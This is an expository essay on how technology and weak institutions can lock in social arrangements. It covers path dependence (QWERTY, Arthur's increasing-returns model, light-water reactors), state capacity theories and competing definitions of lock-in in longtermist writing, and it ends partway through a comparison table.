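# Technological lock-in of social arrangements and the governance of catastrophic risk

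## Technology, institutions and the long-term future

Powerful technology can do lasting damage where institutions are weak. It can make one regime, set of values or distribution of wealth very hard to change, and it can create catastrophic risks that nobody can control. Researchers call the first danger lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely outcomes for some previously uncertain feature of the long-term future. They call the second global catastrophic or existential risk. The two dangers need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

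Suppose that a state of forty million people acquires two technologies within a few years. One is software that can track everyone's movements, messages and payments for less than the old police force cost. The other lets a trained biologist engineer a dangerous pathogen with equipment that costs about as much as a car. The country has an efficient police force and weak courts. The police inspect laboratories and would probably catch the biologist. They also give the ruling party a list of everyone who has begun to organise against it, and any judge who objects is removed. Elections continue, but the opposition never becomes strong enough to win one.

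The same country might instead have independent judges and a free press, but a laboratory inspectorate with eleven staff and no right to enter a building. If the rulers turned the surveillance on their opponents, newspapers would report it and a court would order them to stop. But nobody would enforce the law against unlicensed work on pathogens, even though the law itself is sound.

In one version of the country nobody restrains the rulers, and in the other nobody enforces the law against anyone else. "Weak institutions" describes both accurately, but it isn't much use because it doesn't distinguish the two problems. Lending the efficient police force to the country with the idle inspectors would stop the biologist, but that country's courts would then have to restrain much more effective police.

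### Catastrophes that people survive

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect the long-term prospects of civilisation. An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering it. Existential risk has a key place in the work, according to the *Macrostrategy Research Group* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute in Oxford. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, bases part of its case for the field on society's lack of a concrete picture of what a great future would look like. This ignorance is a reason to worry about arrangements that nobody can later undo.

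A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious damage to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The last part of that definition includes outcomes that people survive. On this view, extinction is so bad largely because of everything it prevents, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would prevent much of the same. If the biologist in the invented country released a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity, and civilisation recovered within a century, the world would have suffered a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The loss might be existential, even without mass death, if the ruling party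 exported its methods until one regime governed everywhere permanently.

The scope of Bostrom's definition depends heavily on the meaning of "potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, objects that genocide already fits the definition, since its perpetrators seek to remove some ways of being human from the earth for ever. A defender can reply that the definition concerns humanity as a whole, whose prospects outlasted the genocides of the past. But somebody must still judge which losses are drastic enough to count, and people will judge differently. Clarke and Whittlestone avoid some of the difficulty by listing global catastrophe, extinction, lock-in and other lasting changes of trajectory separately, so that one can study a very durable regime without first settling how bad it is.

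### Four abilities

An institution is a lasting set of rules that structures how people act, together with the organisations that apply those rules. A court system is an institution, and so is an arms treaty with its inspectors. Institutional capacity is the ability of institutions to reach collective decisions, enforce them, restrain those who govern, and revise the rules. This working division is useful because each ability can fail while the others still work, although real organisations combine them. A parliament may pass a budget, question a minister and amend an old statute in the same week.

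The invented country has so far failed at restraint and enforcement. It could also fail to legislate, even if its parliament saw the danger from home-made pathogens. Clarke and Whittlestone call this the pacing problem, in which governance falls behind technology. Developers know more than regulators about what they have built, companies can outbid governments for skilled staff, and interest groups lobby to keep the rules that suit them. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee.

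Legislators seldom get the rules for a new technology right the first time, so they need to be able to revise them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, count error correction among the main strengths of democracy and argue that the literature on the far future pays too little attention to such institutional dynamics. Their main example is Marx, who predicted a crisis by projecting forward real trends in early industrial capitalism. Wages are now far higher than in his day, and democratic governments built welfare states whose details nobody could have predicted. The example is evidence against assuming that harmful trends will simply continue, but it is a single case, and the correction took generations. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that liberal institutions may need radical updating, for instance because easily reproduced AI voters could break an electoral system.

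*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses the risk that institutions may not have enough time to correct their mistakes. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a limit of even 24 hours would probably have led to a quite different and far riskier course. The thought experiment shows why an institution that corrects its mistakes well at one speed may not do so at another, though it does not establish that such an acceleration will come.

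### Despotic and infrastructural power

Restraint and enforcement correspond closely to two meanings of state power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

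Mann's illustration is a Red Queen who shouts "off with his head" (the line really belongs to Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts). Her despotic power is complete, provided that the victim is at hand. Her infrastructural power is slight, since a subject who gets out of her sight is hard to reach. A modern democratic government cannot behead anyone on a whim, but it can tax income at source, call up a mass of information about every citizen and enforce its will almost anywhere in the country within the day. Mann combined the two dimensions into four ideal types, with rough historical examples:

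| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, helped by literacy, coinage and faster communications, while despotic power has only oscillated. Non-despotic states existed in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC and exist now. Better techniques of government therefore need not bring despotism. Mann points out that these techniques never belonged to the state alone, so society gained from them too. For the invented country, much depends on whether people outside the government can also use cheap surveillance, as they can literacy, or whether it mainly benefits whoever holds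 all the records.

Mann saw a connection between infrastructural and despotic power. In his view, a state with greater reach makes more binding rules, and so becomes more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even while it remains weak against dominant ones. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) goes further and raises the possibility that states use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime. A pathogen emergency might well have a similar effect.

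### The narrow corridor

Mann's table sorts states into types. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson try to explain how a country becomes one type and why it stays that way. They argue that liberty lies in a corridor between a state too strong for its society and a society too strong for its state. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson described the fundamental problem as how to create a centralised authority and then control it. He and Acemoglu call a state that dominates society a Despotic Leviathan, with China as the standard example. Where society dominates the state, as in Yemen or Lebanon, they call the state an Absent Leviathan. A Shackled Leviathan is a strong state controlled by a strong society, and it is the only one of the three in the corridor.

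In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says that liberty comes from people mobilising to defend it, not from checks and balances or clever institutions. If he is right, better-drafted guarantees for judges would not be enough to rescue the invented country. Somebody outside the courts would also have to be able to make the rulers obey the judges.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022) turns the idea into a formal model. An elite builds up state capacity, which funds public goods and helps the elite control citizens. Society builds up its own capacity to organise and act together. The two sides compete for power, with the outcome depending partly on luck, and the winner sets policy. For both sides, capacity costs more to build below a certain threshold than above it because of large fixed costs, such as those of setting up a first tax administration.

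A country's outcome depends on the initial balance of power between its elite and its society. If the elite starts with a large lead, it comes to dominate and the state becomes despotic. If society starts with the lead, the state develops very little capacity. If the two are evenly matched, each keeps investing because the other does, and both grow strong. The book calls this race the Red Queen effect, after the running scene in *Through the Looking-Glass*. The term is unrelated to Mann's queen.

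In this model, a technology that strengthens the state may lift a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced one out of it into despotism. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* summarises Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as supporting greater state capacity and surveillance to stop anyone inventing a devastating technology. Surveillance is difficult to place in the model because it can affect the capacity of both the state and society. Acemoglu and Robinson, following Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, trace society's capacity partly to communication and trust. A government that reads every message gains capacity, but it may also weaken society by eroding that communication and trust.

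The model also implies that state capacity ends up highest in the balanced case, because an elite without a serious rival has less reason to build it. Mann had noticed something similar in the Second World War, when Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised their societies less fully than Britain did. So removing restraints on rulers may not reliably improve enforcement. It is uncertain how far this applies to new technology, because those wartime governments needed the cooperation of many people, and automation could reduce that need.

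The evidence for the model is historical and rather selective. Acemoglu and Robinson compare Prussia, which became despotic, with Switzerland, which became inclusive, and Switzerland with Montenegro, which hardly had a state until the twentieth century. Prussia and Switzerland had both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, and Switzerland and Montenegro both had mountains and clans. These similarities make it harder to attribute the outcomes to large structural differences, but three illustrative cases cannot test a general theory. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) takes a broader approach, using language models to score the power of state and society over time. The scores largely agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's book. Britain and the United States end inside the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. But the models were very probably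 trained on the book and commentary on it, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The paper also wrongly places Mobutu's regime in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before independence in 1960, although he took power in 1965.

A state can also be both repressive and weak. The book calls this a Paper Leviathan, a state that looks functional but whose institutions help the elite take the nation's wealth and do little to protect anyone. The book gives Colombia as one example. With cheap surveillance and cheap pathogens, such a state could watch the opposition on camera while leaving its laboratories uninspected.

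Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to put pressure on societies in both directions. Stronger surveillance and control would push them towards the Despotic Leviathan. The spread of AGI to private groups would push them towards the Absent Leviathan, as the state lost legitimacy and the means to govern. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, while the paper uses a lower threshold, the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The argument is conceptual, not empirical. Perhaps its most useful claim is that the corridor was always an equilibrium that depended on the technology of its time, with no guarantee that it would last.

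### Why persistence matters

People who think in thousands of years might wonder why they should care about courts and inspectors. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the effect on the far future is what matters most about anything people do now. It compares humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose decisions about what to study matter mainly for the rest of her life and much less for the enjoyment they bring now. The comparison holds only if some choices have lasting effects, and the standard objection is that almost none do. Later governments repeal reforms, states collapse, and the effects of any one action eventually "wash out".

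If a reform makes the world better by one unit a year at first, and the effect halves every century, the total benefit is 100/ln 2, or about 144 units, however long civilisation lasts. If the effect held steady for a million years, the total would be a million units. Even a one per cent chance of that would be worth 10,000 units in expectation, about seventy times as much as the reform that fades.

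*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill published by Forethought, argues against the position that longtermists should work only on preventing extinction. That position rests on the view, common among longtermists, that extinction is the one effect that plainly does not fade, so nobody can predictably improve the quality of the future if humanity survives. MacAskill says that to escape this objection, an effect must be path dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened, must last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and must predictably change the expected value of the future. Predictability matters because nobody would have a reason to adopt even a constitution that lasted a million years if its effects were as likely to be bad as good.

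MacAskill also doubts that preventing human extinction is as valuable as people assume, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. That leaves roughly one chance in four that the region stays empty, so preventing extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, if the replacements were as good as humanity. These figures are guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them.

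MacAskill's argument about AI takeover is stronger because it does not depend on the figures. AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who opposes that outcome on long-term grounds has already judged one lasting civilisation to be worse than another, and so has little reason to refuse the same comparison between lasting political orders. A sceptic can answer that human-directed futures are far more like one another than like a future under AI. MacAskill accepts that this may be true, but thinks human-directed futures would still differ greatly in value. Whether a political order could last long enough for the difference to matter is an empirical question, and history so far has been one of almost constant change.

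## How early choices become hard to reverse

Some arrangements have outlasted the conditions that produced them. Most English-language keyboards still use the QWERTY layout, which dates from the 1870s and eased a mechanical fault in early typewriters. In the 1980s, economists developed a theory of how a small early advantage can become almost impossible to overturn. Political scientists have since applied this theory to institutions, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

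The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events in the distant past, including chance events, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. Present costs and tastes alone cannot explain such an outcome.

### The keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine the typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see them. If a bar jammed, the machine went on printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage and noticed. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout, moving the R into the top row so that a salesman could type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

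QWERTY was not yet well established at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines that used it. Rival machines without typebars could not jam as typebar machines did, and some of them used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row contained ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

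David traces the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices needed typists who knew their keyboards, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. QWERTY machines and QWERTY training therefore made each other more valuable. This is an example of increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Retraining a typist was also expensive, while moving the keys on a new machine had become cheap, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

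David believed the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard would have covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He also warned that one story could not show how much of the world works this way.

### Arthur's two technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the argument a mathematical form. Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gains 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every previous adopter of the one they choose.

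If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, someone who prefers B gets 10 + 0.1*b* from B and 8 + 0.1*a* from A. She picks A only if 0.1(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, so A must lead by more than 20 adopters.

| A's lead over B | Advantage of A for someone who prefers A | Advantage of A for someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
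| 100 | 12 | 8 |

Until one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, each person picks the one she prefers, assuming that ties go to the preferred technology. Each choice is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Once A is 21 ahead, the next person picks A whatever her preference, which widens the lead, so everyone after her picks A too. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, treats this threshold and the matching one for B as absorbing barriers, points at which the random movement stops for good.

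The average time to reach a barrier can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is *d*, the next adoption changes its square to either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)². The average of these is *d*² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adoption on average. It has to reach 21², or 441, which takes 441 adoptions on average. An individual run can take as few as 21 adoptions, and some take more than a thousand.

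If both technologies start with the same number of adopters, each wins half the time. A head start of ten adopters raises A's chance to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent. If B were already 200 adopters ahead, ten more for A would not change the outcome. With B that far ahead, even someone who preferred A would get a payoff 18 higher from B, so a government would have to pay her more than 18 to choose A.

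Economists call a market locked in when ordinary incentives no longer change the outcome. This is a form of entrenchment, which is any process that makes an arrangement harder to change. A market can be locked in without affecting the long-term future.

Neither technology in the example is better overall. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, shows how the worse technology can win if the two improve at different rates. Suppose that at first A is worth 10 to everyone and B is worth 8, but that each adoption adds 0.1 to A's value or 0.3 to B's. The first person chooses A because it is worth more to her at the time, and everyone after her does the same for the same reason. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20. B is still worth 8, though it would be worth 38 if all those people had chosen it instead.

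These results depend on returns that keep rising. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In such a market, the technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, so both technologies survive. Arthur notes that both may also survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off. B's defeat is permanent in the model partly because there is no third technology and each adopter chooses only once.

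### Light-water reactors

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applied the theory to nuclear power. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan describes light water as dominant despite a reputation as inferior to other designs, and attributes its success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and paid for much of its development. By the time utilities wanted civilian reactors, engineers knew far more about light water than about the alternatives.

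In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. American utilities then bought all their commercial plants between 1963 and 1975, which left little time for a design that developed more slowly to catch up.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a different explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission tried heavy-water, sodium-graphite, organic-moderated and fast breeder reactors, and found light water the most economical and reliable in its experiments and demonstration plants. It concentrated on light water after the alternatives had failed in the second round of demonstrations.

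If that is right, the better technology may have won, although the trial took place after years of naval investment in light water, and its results might reflect that experience as much as the design. Cowan's account is also hard to confirm, because nobody can observe how well gas or heavy water would have performed with the same support. There is good evidence that light water had a head start, but it is much less certain that it was the inferior technology.

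### Avoidable mistakes

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis turned this kind of doubt into a general objection. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard and found it weak. Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy tests, and a 1956 government trial gave no good reason to retrain typists. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that QWERTY and foreign variants such as the French AZERTY were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and the technical problems of the time.

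In a paper of 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** early events determine the outcome, but nobody loses by it. A country that drives on the left is no worse off than one that drives on the right.
- **Second degree:** the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but people could not have known this when they chose.
- **Third degree:** people could have known, and could have avoided the mistake at a cost worth paying, but made it anyway.

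They hold that only the third degree is a real economic failure, and that it is rare because somebody can usually profit by preventing it. In the example where B improves faster, B's owner could pay the first adopter slightly more than 2 to choose it, the second slightly more than 1.7, and so on. After seven adopters and about 8 in total payments, B would be more attractive even without a subsidy. An investor who foresaw B's potential would lend the owner the money.

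David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the classification was of limited use for studying history and misleading for economic policy. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a fuller answer in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He grants that avoidability is a sensible test for a policymaker, who cannot act on what nobody knows, but a historian explaining why societies diverged has no reason to ignore unavoidable errors. He also points out that the investor's remedy works only if the investor can collect the gains. When firms cluster in one city, for instance, much of the benefit goes to their neighbours.

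The objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer the far future. MacAskill requires effects to be predictable, which rules out much of second-degree path dependence. Arthur's model suggests that a small early intervention can be enough, but only if the person intervening already knows which technology to support. Pierson reports that the economist Paul Krugman, a leading theorist of increasing returns, doubted that governments could identify winners in advance.

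### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Pierson's main reply is that Liebowitz and Margolis take for granted the institutions that let people in markets invest for the long term. Patents and capital markets help an inventor wait for a return. People who write a constitution or set up an honest court can't patent their work or raise venture capital against its future benefits.

Pierson uses Arthur's four conditions that produce increasing returns and, following the economic historian Douglass North, applies them to institutions. New institutions have high set-up costs. Officials and citizens learn how to work within the rules they have. Rules become more useful when they fit with other rules. A bankruptcy law, for example, depends on courts, accountants and lenders who understand it. People also act on what they expect others to do, so few will put effort into a new political party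 unless they think others will join.

North focused mainly on how institutions support one another. People learn the skills that existing rules reward, and if those rules reward piracy, he observed, they will learn to be good pirates. He used this to explain why poor countries often fail to copy the institutions of rich ones. Replacing one law may achieve little while organisations and habits still suit the old one.

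Pierson adds that those who hold power can use it to rewrite the rules, a mechanism with no close equivalent in the keyboard market. A party that wins a narrow majority can change the electoral law, appoint sympathetic judges or cut off its opponents' funds, making its next victory easier. Small differences in power can grow large this way. They also become harder to see, because opponents who expect to lose stop openly challenging the winners. In the invented country of the first section, the main effect of removing a single judge might be that people stop bringing cases, rather than any change to the case he was hearing.

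The forces that correct mistakes are also weaker in politics than in markets. A failing ministry seldom faces a competitor that can take its customers. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and politicians discount distant benefits. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to address the long-term finances of Social Security because he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Many institutions are also designed to be difficult to change. Legislators who expect to lose power protect their agencies from their successors, even if this means giving up control themselves.

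Governments can order everyone to switch at once, which scattered buyers and sellers cannot do. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system. Railways show why such an order might help. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on EH.net, new lines have nearly always adopted their neighbours' gauge, even when engineers favoured another, and operators of existing lines are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do too. An authority that can make them all convert together removes that obstacle but not the cost of new track, and Pierson thinks governments will rarely force a change when such costs are high.

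He shows that political arrangements reinforce themselves in several ways, but he gives no general measure of how strong these effects are. He also defines path dependence narrowly, as self-reinforcement. Some historians use the term more broadly, to include cases where an early event shapes later ones by provoking a reaction against it.

### Measuring persistence

Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who counted the voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the American population, or half that share for groups open to only one sex. She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades, and ten were still above it.

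Pierson reads these figures as evidence of striking continuity, given how much America changed in the meantime. They also show that three-quarters of the older associations had fallen below the threshold, though many still had large memberships. Because Skocpol counted only associations that had already become very large, her figures don't show how a typical new one would fare.

Economists have looked for persistence over much longer periods. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the Danish economist Ester Boserup's idea about the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so in plough societies men tended to do the fieldwork while women worked at home. Boserup suggested that beliefs about women's proper place grew out of this division of labour and survived after most people had left farming.

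Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn estimated what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. They took records of traditional farming from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 ethnic groups, and used language to link those groups to modern populations. After allowing for differences in historical conditions and present income, they found that women's labour force participation in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in countries where nobody's had.

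Societies that already restricted women might have been more inclined to adopt the plough, which would reverse the explanation. To address this, the three economists compared places where the land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, with places where it suited crops that benefit less, such as sorghum and millet, and the association remained. They also studied the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws and economy but have different ancestries. Daughters of families from plough-using countries were less likely to work outside the home.

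These results concern differences between populations. Even a gap as large as 15 points can persist while the arrangement itself changes greatly almost everywhere. During the twentieth century, for example, women entered paid work in large numbers in many countries with a long history of ploughing.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly raised a statistical problem with persistence studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. If Norway and Sweden have similar histories and similar outcomes, they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its result. Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In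 most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable had.

Researchers can answer Kelly's criticism by correcting their estimates for the resemblance between neighbours, or by comparing places on either side of an old border. The evidence from immigrants' children partly answers it for the plough, because it removes differences in present surroundings. Some of the problem remains, since the countries the families left are neighbours of one another. Many of the effects may still be real, but the very high statistical confidence that such studies report is poor evidence by itself, and each result needs its own check.

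### Early plasticity, later rigidity

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill applies a similar pattern to whole civilisations, calling it "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his comparison of history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. His main example is China, where many schools of philosophy competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought, before the unification of 221 BC. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideological change was still possible but much harder. MacAskill thinks that the world is now in a comparable period of open competition, and that advanced technology could end it.

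The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of plasticity and little evidence that the present is unusually plastic. Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill writes of homogeneity and a single global culture, which suggests that some plasticity has already been lost. Schliesser also points out that historians call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. China had many rulers then, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped rival ideas survive. Anyone who values plasticity should therefore study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, which he says MacAskill's argument leaves out. Technology also does not always reduce variety, since writing preserved old doctrines but made room for many new ones.

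The lack of a measure is a serious gap. In Arthur's model, an observer who knows whether the lead is 5 or 50 can work out how much one more adopter matters, but nobody has a comparable number for the world's moral views. Schliesser's point about institutions is easier to accommodate. Pierson's mechanisms offer one possible explanation of why a unified state would make ideas more rigid, since the state can decide which texts officials must know and reward families for teaching them. If so, the rigidity depended on a particular institution and could end with it. The Chinese government abolished the imperial examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell within seven years.

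This literature suggests that some norms and institutions persist for centuries, though researchers often cannot say how strongly. Permanence would require much more, because an arrangement could last indefinitely only if its risk of ending kept falling towards zero. An arrangement with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each century would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand. Increasing returns can lower the risk from dissenters within a system by making it increasingly hard to leave, but they offer much less protection against conquest, a new technology or a generation that no longer wants what the system provides.

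## What counts as lock-in

A long record of survival does not show that a law is locked in, since even a law that has stood for a thousand years may be abolished in the next century. People who write about the long-term future use "lock-in" for something stronger than long survival, but they disagree about what it is. Some definitions exclude a regime whose dictator could reform it but never will, and some include a free society that is simply content with what it has.

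### Ability, persistence and control

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, equates losing humanity's potential with "getting locked into a bad set of futures". According to a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Ord introduces the term by saying that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". His test is whether people are still able to change the arrangement. If the invented country of the first section made its ruling party supreme for ever, that rule would be locked in once nobody had a realistic way of removing it.

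The word "nobody" makes Ord's definition hard to apply. The party leader could repeal the rule tomorrow, but an ordinary citizen could not. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) raises this objection. To apply the definition, one has to decide which people or systems matter and what options they have. That is hard to settle for an AI system whose designers made it dislike certain changes, because it may be fully able to make them and still never do so.

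Under a second approach, a feature of society is locked in if it lasts. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century lock in*, uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions and ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Whether a society counts as locked in then depends on how finely one describes it. MacAskill gives the example of a "common-sense utopia", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes as a world of a hundred billion happy people free to do almost anything that harms no one else. If it lasted for thousands of years, it would stay in the same state under a loose description, even though people had changed their customs and beliefs many times. Few people would call that lock-in. But under a very detailed description, no society stays in the same state for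 a week.

In the earlier *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) considered a narrower case, a "singleton" led by an AGI whose values do not change and are therefore locked in. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system, and it need not be oppressive. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth.

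Riedel's version is useful for studying feasibility because it describes a specific mechanism. But it is too narrow for a general definition, because two rival powers with permanently fixed values could settle the future just as firmly as a singleton could.

### Falling uncertainty

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by predictability. They consider a feature of the long-term future locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

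Suppose that a new federation might end up with any of four constitutions, each with a probability of 25 per cent. One faction then gains control of the army, and the probabilities become 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. Shannon entropy offers a way to measure the change. It multiplies each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal, then adds the results:

- **Before:** 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits.
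- **After:** (0.97 × 0.044) + (3 × 0.01 × 6.64) = about 0.24 bits.

The event has removed about 88 per cent of the uncertainty. This measure is only an illustration and does not come from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who set no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or for a significant reduction in it. It also takes no account of value, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits whether the likely winner is the best or the worst of the four constitutions.

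A historian who found a secret treaty in an archive might become much more certain about the future, even though only her knowledge had changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore judge stability from the position of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than anyone alive, but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. By this standard, a real person can be unsure whether something is locked in. For example, she might think it 50 per cent likely that the observer would give a new constitution a very high chance of lasting.

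Their main concern is global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. The set may contain more than one system of values, so the two rival powers would qualify. The lock-in also doesn't have to be permanent. If it lasted a billion years and ended when civilisation met aliens, it would still count, provided that it had substantially affected how valuable the long-run future was.

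The phrase "at a particular time" is harder to defend, because the probability of one constitution could climb from 25 to 97 per cent over three centuries without changing much in any single year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that there might never be a sharp point at which lock-in occurs. A group might first make society stable in other respects, then slowly become more confident about its values.

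### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he sees no clear line between lock-in and other lasting effects. In his view lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that are avoidable, very long-lasting and predictably good or bad, the three conditions in the first section. According to a footnote in Forethought's collection, the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion when he was drafting the essay, and it risks making people underestimate how much they could achieve.

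The third condition introduces value, which the entropy calculation leaves out. Suppose two would-be hegemons are competing, and the world will end up in one of two equally likely final orders, one much better than the other. The better order has a 60 per cent chance if the first power wins and a 40 per cent chance if the second does. Either victory reduces the uncertainty only from 1 bit to 0.97, so hardly anything has been locked in. But the expected value of the future is higher if the first power wins, by a fifth of the difference in value between the two orders.

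In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is created. He thinks the system of government might change dramatically in either case, but that which country became dominant could still matter over the long run. The example depends heavily on being able to predict which victory would be better, and people in the two countries would probably disagree about that.

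### Seven hard cases

A world dictatorship run by an unchanging AI that nobody can remove counts as lock-in under every definition, but the definitions differ on less clear cases. The table applies each definition as worded, though the sources discuss only some of these cases.

| Case | Ord: almost impossible to change | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman: far fewer likely outcomes | Riedel: AGI singleton with stable values | MacAskill: persistent path-dependence |
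|---|---|---|---|---|
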